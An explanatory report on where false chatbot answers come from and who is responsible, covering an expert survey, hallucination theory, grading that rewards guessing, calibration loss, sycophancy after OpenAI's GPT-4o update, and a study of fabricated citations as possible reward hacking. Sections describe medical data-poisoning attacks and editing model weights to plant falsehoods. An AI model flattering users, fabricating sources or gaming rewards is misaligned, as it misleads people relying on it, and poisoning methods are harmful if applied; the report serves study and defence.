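The study's website, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the finding as assigning primary responsibility to "frontier developers", along with governments, regulators and standards bodies. The experts rated a broader group than frontier developers. It covered anyone who creates general-purpose foundation models, including the non-profit Allen Institute as well as OpenAI.

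### Why the experts looked upstream, and why some did not

One expert compared AI developers to social media companies, saying that individuals are responsible for the misinformation they share but platforms are the best place to intervene. The comparison supports placing responsibility above the user, but less clearly on the developer, because a social media platform presents and distributes content to the public, which is closer to what a deployer does. This distinction matters much more for the pharmacy's chatbot than for ChatGPT, which is developed and deployed by the same company.

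Some experts raised this objection themselves when discussing a related risk, the pollution of the information ecosystem. One held deployers primarily responsible because they choose the distribution channels, default settings, ranking and guardrails, and monitor the product. Another thought the majority had overestimated what general-purpose developers can do, perhaps because companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are both developers and deployers. This expert thought such companies could much more easily act as deployers, for example by limiting access for vulnerable people, than solve the problem in the model.

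Saeri and colleagues defend the emphasis on developers partly by arguing that a measure built into a model can reduce many risks at once. They add that deployers and users would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. Their examples are dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and AI systems that pursue goals of their own. The argument is strong for those risks but does not easily apply to the wrong dose, which a pharmacist could catch before the parent read it.

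They also say that sharing responsibility widely can add layers of protection, so that one party catches what another misses. But it may also leave nobody accountable, which they call an "accountability sink". They conclude that general-purpose developers and governance actors should keep the main responsibility, and that the other parties should add protection without replacing them.

### Three senses in one score

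The survey defined responsibility as a combination of obligation (the extent to which an actor should lead efforts against a risk), capability (having the skills and resources to do so) and causal influence (the extent to which the actor causes or contributes to the harm). These correspond closely to duty, ability to prevent and causation, but the definition leaves out legal liability.

Each actor received a single score for all three senses. An expert might give a regulator a 4 because it has a strong duty to act, although it did nothing to produce the wrong dose. The same expert might give the base model's developer a 4 because its training method made the model likely to invent answers, although the developer cannot check the pharmacy's answers. The scores would be identical, but the two situations call for different responses. A single score could also hide the pharmacy's position in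 the case of the old article, where it has an easy remedy but lacks both the technical skill and the resources that the definition of capability emphasises.

Saeri and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not separate who could act, who should act and whose action would be decisive. The high scores for developers are therefore evidence that experts expect developers to do much of the work of addressing false output. They are poor evidence that developers cause most false answers and no evidence of who should compensate the parent.

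The experts may also have had different risks in mind. The definition of false information they received covers falsehoods that AI systems inadvertently produce or spread. But four of the five expert comments that the study prints under this heading mention scams, fraud or political propaganda, which belong mainly to other categories in the same taxonomy. One expert cited the cost of scams in Australia, and another wrote about false information that keeps governments in power. Experts who were thinking of organised deception may have scored the actors differently from those who were thinking of hallucination.

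The severity ratings reflect this large scale. False information ranked fifth of the 24 risks, and the experts gave it an average 12.8% probability of causing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took further measures. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Governments are an obvious choice to deal with harm of that size, but that does not make them equally responsible for an individual wrong answer.

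### Who sat on the panel

The employer is known for 227 of the 272 experts:

| Employer | Experts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University | 102 | 45% |
| Other research organisation | 54 | 24% |
| Other company | 30 | 13% |
| Other organisation | 20 | 9% |
| Government | 12 | 5% |
| Frontier AI company | 9 | 4% |

More than two thirds of these people worked in research, and few worked for the developers or governments to which the panel assigned the most responsibility. This gave the panel some independence, but it also left few members with inside knowledge of what a developer can correct during training. The published categories do not show how many members had run a chatbot for customers. About 79% of those whose region is known came from North America or Europe.

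Self-selection may have made the panel more worried than experts in general. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who volunteer for a study of AI risks and rate only the risks they specialise in may well consider those risks unusually serious.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study. A bank is more likely to deploy AI than to develop a general-purpose model, so it could benefit if developers rather than deployers were held responsible. According to Saeri and colleagues, the bank reviewed the study's design but did not influence the collection, analysis or reporting of the data. The results show no sign of such influence.

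A larger or more balanced panel might shift the scores, but it would probably not remove the disagreement. Saeri and colleagues regard disputes over responsibility as largely normative, whereas they regard disputes over who is exposed to a risk as largely factual. Two experts can agree on every step that led to the wrong dose and still disagree about whether the party closest to the parent or the one that built the model should have prevented it.

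## What pre-training contributes

A base model may give the wrong dose of a children's syrup because its training text contained too little on the subject, so it generates a plausible number. It may also repeat a wrong dose that appeared in the text.

### Errors from clean text

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how gaps turn into falsehoods. Three of the four researchers were at OpenAI and one was at Georgia Tech. They asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it replied 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

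Kalai and colleagues set bad data aside by assuming that the training text contains no errors at all. They then compare writing a statement with judging one. Suppose a model has to sort a pile of statements into valid and invalid. Half the pile comes from the training text and is valid, and the other half consists of plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can do this sorting, because it gives every statement a probability. Call the set of plausible valid statements V, the set of plausible errors E, and their sizes |V| and |E|. The model counts a statement as valid if its probability is above 1/|E|. Then, for any base model:

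err ≥ 2 × mis − |V|/|E| − δ

Here *err* is the probability that a statement the model writes is an error, and *mis* is the misclassification rate, the share of the pile the model sorts wrongly. The last term, δ (delta), measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to everything it counts as valid and the share of genuine text that falls in that set.

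The bound is easy to check for one person whose birthday never appears in the text. A model with no information about the birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date falls below it and counts as invalid, including the right one. The whole valid half of the pile is therefore misclassified, and *mis* is 1/2. There is one valid date, and δ is zero because nothing passes the threshold. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often this model would name a wrong date.

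A model that cannot tell valid statements from errors will write errors, and some kinds of statement are much easier to judge than others. Base models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern that a model could learn. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) distinguishes systematic facts, whose truth follows from rules, from arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only from observations.

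The bound is useful only if δ is small, and pre-training tends to make it small. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions of the training text, and pre-training adjusts the model to improve those predictions. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this explanation. The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions but became less so after reinforcement learning.

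### Facts that appear only once

A developer can estimate how many facts are missing from its training text by counting the facts that appear exactly once. The method goes back to Alan Turing. For example, if a birdwatcher has logged a hundred birds, and twenty of them are the only one of their species in the log, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly one in five.

Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to questions and answers. They call a question a singleton if the training text answers it exactly once, not counting any "I don't know". For arbitrary facts, they prove that the following holds with a probability of at least 99%, whatever method the developer uses to train the model:

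err ≥ sr − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

| Symbol | Meaning | Birthday example |
|---|---|---|
| err | Probability that the base model gives a wrong answer | The result |
| sr | Singleton rate: the number of singletons divided by N | 0.20 |
| K | Number of possible wrong answers to a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ) | 364, so 2/K is about 0.005 |
| N | Number of training examples | 100 million, so √N is 10,000 |
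| ln N | Natural logarithm of N | 18.4, so the third term is about 0.015 |
| δ | Miscalibration, as above, now measured over questions and answers | Left open |

The error rate in the example is at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 0.18, minus δ. A well-calibrated base model would therefore give a wrong date for at least about 18% of birthday questions. The third term grows as the collection shrinks, so the bound drops to about 0.08 with a million examples. With 100,000 it falls below zero and no longer limits how low the error rate can be. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model whose error rate in this example would be at most about 0.20, so for large collections the bound is close to the lowest error rate that any calibrated model can achieve.

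Kalai and colleagues give the proof in a supplement. Answers missing from the training text cannot influence training, so they can be treated as if they were drawn at random after training has finished. A bigger model or a better design therefore does not make them easier to guess.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) address the limits of better training text in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their paper published in *Nature*. They show that a developer cannot solve the problem just by removing every error from the text and adding plenty of examples of people admitting ignorance. A calibrated base model learns how often people decline to answer a question, but this does not teach it to decline when it lacks the answer itself.

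The theorem has several assumptions, and they matter for how far it applies to a pharmacy's chatbot:

- **No errors in the text.** Real text has them, so Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher.
- **No pattern in the answers.** Each question has one correct answer, independent of all the others. This is true enough of birthdays. A dose of syrup depends partly on the child's weight and the strength of the product, so a model could work some of it out.
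- **One way to write each answer.** Kalai and colleagues again expect more errors if there are several.
- **Questions that resemble the text.** The 18% applies if people ask about each person about as often as the training text does. Users who ask mostly about celebrities will see fewer errors, and users who ask about their neighbours will see more.

An earlier version of the theorem, which Kalai and Santosh Vempala published in 2024, did not cover questions or admissions of ignorance. *Innovation* (2026) separates two conclusions that people draw from it: that a calibrated model must hallucinate at all, and that it hallucinates about as often as it meets unseen facts. The basic 2024 bound no longer guaranteed any hallucination once the training text was large enough, and Kalai and Vempala needed a further assumption about the probabilities of facts to prevent this. It is unreasonable to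 demand that a developer produce a calibrated base model that never errs, but the developer can lower the error rate by collecting text that covers more facts.

The empirical evidence mostly supports the theory. In simulations, Miao and Kearns varied how much of the training data was new to the model, and hallucination changed as the theory predicts, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*. Commercial models rarely get national capitals wrong, and the training text mentions nearly all of these capitals many times.

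Singletons are a weaker explanation for invented references, such as the "2019 trial by Dr Lindqvist" that a pharmacy's chatbot might cite. Researchers publicise their work, so a real paper usually appears on several web pages, and Kalai and colleagues would expect few to appear only once in the training data. Yet made-up references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. This is consistent with the theorem, which gives only a minimum error rate. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store publication titles, less reliable than a database built from the same text. Their clearer example of an unsuitable model is letter-counting. DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in DEEPSEEK, which has one, probably in part because it receives the word as a few multi-letter tokens. DeepSeek-R1 counts correctly after spelling out the word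 in its reasoning.

### Inevitable only for base models

Kalai and colleagues reject the common conclusion from results like these that language models will always hallucinate. They describe a trivial system that never hallucinates because it answers a fixed list of questions from a database, uses a calculator for sums, and says "I don't know" to everything else.

The system says "I don't know" far more often than people do in ordinary text. This makes it badly calibrated as a predictor of text, so δ is large and the theorem's bound no longer forces it to make errors. Pre-training pushes δ towards zero, but post-training has other aims and can teach a model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist in finished assistants largely because tests reward guessing, which is a matter for the later stages. On their account, many falsehoods originate in pre-training but are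 best prevented afterwards. The same developer is usually in charge of both stages.

### Myths and lopsided text

Training text contains errors, and a model that predicts the text well can sometimes repeat them. For example, a base model may complete "If you go out with wet hair, you will" with "catch a cold" because people usually finish the sentence that way, even though the claim is false.

The best-known test for such imitated falsehoods is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. It has 817 questions on which people often repeat a misconception. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Within a model family, larger models generally did worse, presumably because they had learned the misconceptions better. The researchers had chosen many of the questions because GPT-3 got them wrong,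 so the scores exaggerate how often models repeated misconceptions in everyday use.

Developers have since reduced the problem, mainly in post-training. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI found that the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but improved greatly after post-training. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which later training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Myths are comparatively easy to correct because somebody has usually written down that they are false, which isn't the case for a clinical trial that a model invents.

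Training text can also cause a model to produce false output when every sentence in the text is true, if some statements are much more common than others. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue that a frequent association can override a fact the model has learned. In one of their examples, a model has to choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who did not formulate the theory of special relativity. It may choose Einstein, despite the "not", because his name so often appears near the word "relativity".

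A test of this idea used 2,925 questions, each with a description that fitted two similar scientists and one fact that ruled out one of them. Each model also answered separate questions about the relevant facts. Error rates on the main questions ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its error rate may be artificially low. Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a low reasoning setting, got 23.9% wrong. In about three fifths of those cases, it failed to use facts it could recall, since it answered both separate questions correctly.

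Lopsided training text has not been shown to cause these errors. Hu and colleagues could not see the models' training data, so they did not measure how often any association occurred in it. Errors were less common when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so a simple bias toward famous names does not explain them. The researchers suspect narrower associations, such as those between a person and a prize or an institution. When they put profiles of both scientists into the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. A deployer that supplies the relevant facts can therefore prevent many of these errors without knowing what was wrong with the training text.

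### Facts that have changed

The training text ends at a cutoff date, which *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research* (2026) includes in its list of what models inherit from their data. A base model has no information about later events. Changes shortly before the cutoff are also a problem, because the training text contains only a few pages written after them and years of pages written before. If a medicines regulator halves the recommended dose of a syrup in the last month before the cutoff, most of the training text about the syrup will still give the old dose.

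Filtering for truth helps little here, because the old pages were right when they were written. The developer could remove or mark pages by date, but it would have to know which facts had changed. It is easier to supply current documents through retrieval. In an early test, this raised GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA, a set of questions that includes changing facts, by 32.6% to 49.0%, according to *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026).

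### Planted falsehoods

Some false text is in the training data on purpose. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, tested how little of it is needed to do damage. They replaced a small part of The Pile, a popular public collection of training text, with false medical articles written by a language model. They then compared models trained on the altered text with models trained on the original.

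Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens with medical misinformation made a model more likely to spread medical errors. In an experiment on vaccines, this meant replacing a million of 100 billion tokens with 2,000 articles that cost about $5 to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The altered models scored as well as the clean ones on the usual medical tests, so a developer that relied on those tests would not have detected the change.

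Alber and colleagues also counted medical terms in The Pile. Most occurred in papers and abstracts from PubMed, the biomedical research database, so training on a large amount of reputable text did not protect the models. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, while the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. If someone planted false pages about an obscure cough syrup, the training data would contain few true pages to offset them. Rare products may therefore be easier to attack, although the counts alone do not establish this.

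The experiment simulated an attack on models much smaller than today's commercial assistants. For a training text the size of GPT-6 Astra's, an attacker would need at least 200,000 articles at the same proportions. These would still be cheap to write, but getting them past a developer's filters and into the training mix would be harder. Alber and colleagues skipped that step by placing their articles directly in the data. Post-training might also correct some of the damage.

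Poisoning involves an attacker outside the usual chain of developer, fine-tuner, deployer and user. The attacker's articles are disinformation, but when the chatbot repeats them to a parent, none of the companies involved intends to mislead anyone, and the attacker may be impossible to find.

### Traces of hallucination in the base model

If many hallucinations begin in pre-training, the base model should already show some sign of them. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looks for such a sign in the neurons, or small computing units, of six open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion weights.

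Gao and colleagues, all at Tsinghua University, asked each model trivia questions, repeating each question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered falsely, never saying that it did not know. For each reply, they measured how much every neuron contributed while the model produced the answer itself, excluding filler such as "The answer is". They then trained a simple statistical classifier to recognise the false answers, with a penalty that made it ignore most neurons. Depending on the model, the classifier needed only 1 to 35 neurons in every 100,000. They called the neurons that indicated a false answer H-neurons.

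On fresh trivia questions, the H-neuron classifiers were right 70% to 84% of the time, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The H-neuron classifiers also worked on biomedical questions. On questions about things that do not exist, such as an imaginary medicine, they did well for five models but failed for Llama-3.1-8B, where they scored 43% and the random-neuron classifiers scored 51%. When the researchers amplified the H-neurons, the models generally became more willing to accept false premises, abandon correct answers when a user expressed doubt, and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons are involved in a general tendency to comply, and that making up an answer is one form of it.

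To find out when the neurons took on this role, they applied each classifier, without retraining, to the finished model's base model. They measured the chance that a false answer would score higher than a true one, which is 50% for a classifier that guesses at random. All six classifiers clearly beat that on all three sets of questions, and those for the two Mistral models scored over 86% on trivia.

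Gao and colleagues also compared each neuron's weights before and after post-training, and ranked the neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). The H-neurons' average rank was about 0.97 in the larger Mistral model. In the Gemma and Llama models, the averages were significantly above the midpoint of 0.5, but some were not far above 0.58. Post-training therefore changed the H-neurons much less than most other neurons in one model, but only somewhat less in several others.

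The transfer test is good evidence that the signal exists before post-training, but weaker evidence that the H-neurons cause false answers, because a neuron might activate when the model is given unfamiliar material without causing it to guess.

In September 2026, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues re-examined the claim in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. They used a somewhat stricter procedure and two related models with 4 billion weights, Gemma 3 and its medical variant MedGemma. Detection still worked. On the same 50-to-100 scale, the classifier for Gemma scored 97% on biomedical questions and 81% on trivia, but only 63% on questions from web searches.

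Switching off the H-neurons in Gemma had a small causal effect, lowering its share of correct trivia answers from 49.6% to 47.2%. Cavus and colleagues regard this as confirmation that the neurons matter, since switching off random neurons in the same layers did not have the same effect. But removing hallucination neurons would ideally make a model more accurate, and Gemma became slightly less accurate. The scoring counted refusals as wrong, so the model may have refused more often, or the neurons may also help it answer correctly. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the model lost other abilities.

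They also found that, of the 22 H-neurons they examined in Gemma, 19 each had at least one close double, a neuron outside the selection whose activity closely tracked its own. A different statistical method chose at most a quarter of the same neurons, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. The classifier probably picks a few neurons from a larger group that carries the same information.

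This undermines the idea that a developer could stop a model from hallucinating by removing a handful of neurons. It does little to weaken the claim that the tendency to hallucinate originates in pre-training, because a whole group of interchangeable neurons could also date from then. Cavus and colleagues tested only post-trained models, so that claim still depends on the transfer test by Gao and colleagues. If the claim is right, a fine-tuner such as Intercom starts with a model that already tends to hallucinate, whatever data it adds.

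### What the developer can change

Filtering training data works best on falsehoods that somebody can recognise, such as hoax sites or pages that contradict a medical reference work. It cannot supply missing facts, and it removes more of them if it discards the only page about a rare medicine. Poisoning is hard to filter out if the planted articles look like ordinary ones. Alber and colleagues therefore also propose checking a model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between drugs, diseases and symptoms. In their tests, this caught 91.9% of harmful content. The check works regardless of how the falsehood got into the model, and a deployer could run it too.

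**Source weighting** means showing the model some text more often than other text, as the Allen Institute did with documents it rated highly. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that Miao and Kearns cut hallucinations by up to 40% by giving selected training examples extra weight. The extra copies add no new facts, but they make the model favour associations it has seen, which raises δ and leaves less probability for guesses. The set-up that the 2026 paper replicates uses artificial facts and a very simple model that predicts each item from the one before it, so a commercial assistant may not see the same reduction.

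Miscalibration can also increase hallucination. The same paper finds that models hallucinate more after differentially private training, which Weidinger and colleagues suggested to guard against leaks of private data. A developer that adopts it may get a model that leaks fewer true facts about people but invents more false ones.

**Documentation** doesn't change the model, but it helps the parties who receive it. Alber and colleagues cite calls for better records of where training data comes from. If Intercom knew its base model's cutoff date and how little the training data said about particular medicines, it could decide where to require retrieved documents. A list of source types, such as the one OpenAI publishes, is too general for this.

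None of these measures can supply facts that were never in public text, such as the pharmacy's new closing time, or stop a search program from fetching a false page while the model is answering. They also cannot protect a model after its release. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (2024) describes how researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a finished model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They verified the method on 1,025 false statements, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. Anyone who can download an open-weight model could try the same, however carefully its developer chose the training text.

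## What post-training and fine-tuning contribute

Post-training can teach a base model to admit ignorance and to stop repeating myths, but it can also leave its guessing unchanged or introduce new falsehoods. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three post-trained assistants, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek, what "PGGB" stands for. The answers were "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", a closed-end investment fund and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the models replied that it did not know.

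### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues blame the way the field grades models. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right, even the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday at random. Developers use such scores to choose data, training methods and the version they release, so a model that guesses has an advantage at every step. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because Kalai and colleagues expect some questions to remain unanswerable however well a model searches.

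Some school exams deal with guessing by taking points away for wrong answers. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering is then:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so *t* is the confidence above which answering is better than abstaining. The penalty is 1 at *t* = 0.5, 3 at *t* = 0.75 and 9 at *t* = 0.9. The September 2025 version of the paper gives a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but 0.75/0.25 is 3, and a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above about 67% confidence. With the correct penalty, a chatbot that is 70% confident of a dose has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. At 80%, its expected score is 0.2 and it should answer.

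Kalai and colleagues want test questions to state the penalty for a wrong answer, an approach they call an open rubric. A made-up load limit for a lift does more harm than a made-up acronym, and a model cannot adjust to the stakes without information about them.

Two small OpenAI models illustrate the problem on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Under ordinary scoring, o4-mini appears better than GPT-5-mini because it answered 20.6% of the questions correctly, against 16.0%. But o4-mini got 76.8% wrong and GPT-5-mini only 20.8%, because GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63.2%. When the prompt stated that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini declined only 1.5% and came out slightly ahead, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

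In February 2026 they also tried a simple remedy on four larger models. Each model answered every question twice, compared the answers, and abstained if they disagreed. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated by subtraction from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
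| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but a developer that adopted it would fall in any accuracy ranking. Under open rubrics, the check raised every model's score at every penalty. Without it, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

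This is good evidence that current scoring penalizes caution, but it doesn't show how much hallucination the scoring causes. Nobody has trained the same model under both kinds of grading for long enough to find out. Developers can resist the incentive, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-5-mini even though the model was less accurate than o4-mini. They also set their own rewards in reinforcement learning, whatever the public rankings measure. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one method, which rewards a model for abstaining when its confidence is below a stated threshold. Test designers, whom discussions of liability usually omit, therefore help cause the problem, but developers can still prevent much of it.

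### Ten tests, and what has changed since

In June 2025 Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten tests behind four influential leaderboards. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On SWE-bench, for example, which tests software repair, an admission of uncertainty scores the same as a faulty repair. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 5 or 6 points for a fair reply with some hallucinations, while an honest "I don't know" could get only 3 or 4 for being unhelpful. Ten tests are a small sample, but Google and OpenAI had published their own models' results on many of them.

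Some evaluations have changed since then. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) also criticises tests that reward guessing, and introduces one that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Scores run from −100 to 100, and abstaining counts as zero. Because the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, guessing improves the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 50%. Anthropic used the same kind of score in its report on Claude Opus 4.6.

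Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, also compiles a widely used ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists the test among the nine in its current index. Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, reports weights of 10% for accuracy on the test and 5% for avoiding hallucination.

Accuracy has twice the weight of avoiding hallucination, but this does not make guessing worthwhile, because Artificial Analysis counts hallucinations as a share of the questions a model did not get right. Suppose a model knows 60 answers out of 100 and has a one-in-four chance on each of the rest. If it guesses all 40, it gains 10 right answers, worth one point on the index. But its other 30 guesses are all wrong, so it loses all five points for avoiding hallucination. The other 85% of the index mostly covers office work, coding and science, so a developer could still rank well with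 a model that guesses.

### Wrong answers in 2026

When the test appeared in November 2025, the best score was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, whereas OpenAI's and xAI's models did well mainly by answering more questions correctly. Developers with similar resources had thus struck different balances between answering and abstaining.

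Later results from Artificial Analysis and two subsequent rankings show how much the leading models have improved. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Score | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 67 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of its time but only the third-highest score, because it gave wrong answers to most of the questions it could not answer correctly instead of declining them. Claude Fable 5.2 gave half as many wrong answers as its predecessor but declined about the same share of questions, so most of the gain seems to have come from knowing more. Changes in the test, now at version 1.1, may also explain part of the gain. Fable 5.2 still gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions it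 did not get right.

These comparisons also cannot isolate the effect of post-training, since new models usually differ in their pre-training too. Nor does a low hallucination rate show that a model knows much. At one point in 2026 a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost every question it did not know, which would have been most of the test.

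Abstention is useful only if models decline questions they would otherwise get wrong. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared reasoning models' responses when they had to choose an answer with their responses when they could decline. Accuracy ranged from 7% to 94%, and abstention from 4% to 46%. In all sixteen combinations of model and test, the models abstained more often on questions they had got wrong than on those they had got right. Abstention therefore gives some indication of which answers would be wrong, though the models still answer many questions incorrectly.

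Training a model to admit ignorance may do little to prevent errors that do not come from a missing fact. Hu and colleagues tested for such errors with 500 everyday questions in which an obvious association points to the wrong answer. One question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, overlooking that the car has to get there too. The error rates were 3.6% for Gemini, 8.8% for GPT, 16.2% for Claude and 36.4% for DeepSeek.

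### Confidence after reinforcement learning

Post-training can also make a model's probabilities a worse guide to when a deployer should distrust an answer. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 compared the model's probabilities with its results on part of a multiple-choice exam. Before post-training, the average gap between the two was 0.007, so answers with a probability of 70% were right about 70% of the time. Afterwards, the gap was 0.074. GPT-4 is an old model, and the figures cover only one kind of question. But in a talk about his work with Kalai and colleagues, Vempala described the effect as general. He said post-training destroys calibration, the match between probability and accuracy, because it penalises "I don't know" as much as an error.

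This loss would matter to a pharmacy that wanted to pass doubtful questions to a pharmacist. A rule such as "call a human below 80%" works only if answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. The pharmacy did not cause the loss and cannot restore the original probabilities, but it could measure how often answers at each confidence level are right and adjust its rule.

A model's calibration doesn't determine how often its output is false. Kalai and colleagues note that, at the extremes, a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated, while one that is always right but reports 0% confidence is as badly calibrated as possible. A developer that advertises better calibration has not, by doing so, shown that its model states fewer falsehoods.

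### Training on approval

Training a model to give answers people like can also lead it to give false ones. Developers collect ratings of answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and train the assistant to give answers that the second model rates highly. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2023 that both people and these rating models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. Training on such ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning it agrees with users or flatters them instead of telling the truth.

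In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The update reached users by 25 April, and they soon posted examples of the model praising poor ideas and supporting risky decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that limited sycophancy.

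Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that could stop a release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the model. On the night of 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and the next day it began to restore the earlier version.

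Users helped cause this failure because their ratings were used in training. But no user who rated a response could have foreseen or prevented the result, whereas OpenAI chose the reward, ran the tests and overrode the testers' doubts. To fix it, OpenAI first changed the system prompt, as a deployer can, and then the model, as a developer can. A separate company that had built a product on the updated model could have changed only the prompt. It could have discovered the sycophancy by posing as customers with false beliefs, but it could not have known that a new reward had caused it.

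### Are invented citations a way of earning reward?

A rater who does not look up a made-up clinical trial may approve of an answer that cites it. If training rewards answers for seeming well sourced, inventing references would be reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, putting the predictions and methods on record before any model answered a question.

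The 900 questions covered American federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third obscure but real ones, and a third works that do not exist. Naboulsi put them to twelve open-weight models, four from each of three families: the base model and versions from three later stages of post-training. Each question came in four forms: plain, with a request for at least two citations, with a statement that uncertainty is better than a wrong citation, and with a request for a long answer but no mention of sources. Software, then a language model with web search, checked the roughly 41,000 citations in the 43,200 answers.

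Post-training went with far more fabrication. On obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fake citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% at the final stage. The request for citations had an even more striking effect:

- In base models, it lowered the share of answers with a fake citation from 9.0% to 0.8%.
- In post-trained models, it raised the share from 34.2% to 73.7%. Asking for a long answer instead raised it only to about 45%, so length explains just part of the increase.

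Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most on obscure works, where a real answer exists but the model probably cannot recall it. The results did not show this pattern. The test had limited power to detect it with the original twelve models, but it was also absent when Naboulsi added three more.

Naboulsi also tested whether a careless grader would encourage the behaviour by training a simple program to choose between answers using only surface features of their citations, such as their number and format. The program chose the final model's answer over the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance. A grader like this rewards the number of citations more than how scholarly they look.

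Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, because the study never varied the reward. Post-trained models also follow instructions better, and a model that complies with a request for sources it cannot check will invent some. Another reason for doubt is that most of the increase appeared after the training on example answers, before any training on preferences or rewards. People may have chosen those examples partly for their citations, but the model was not yet receiving any reward.

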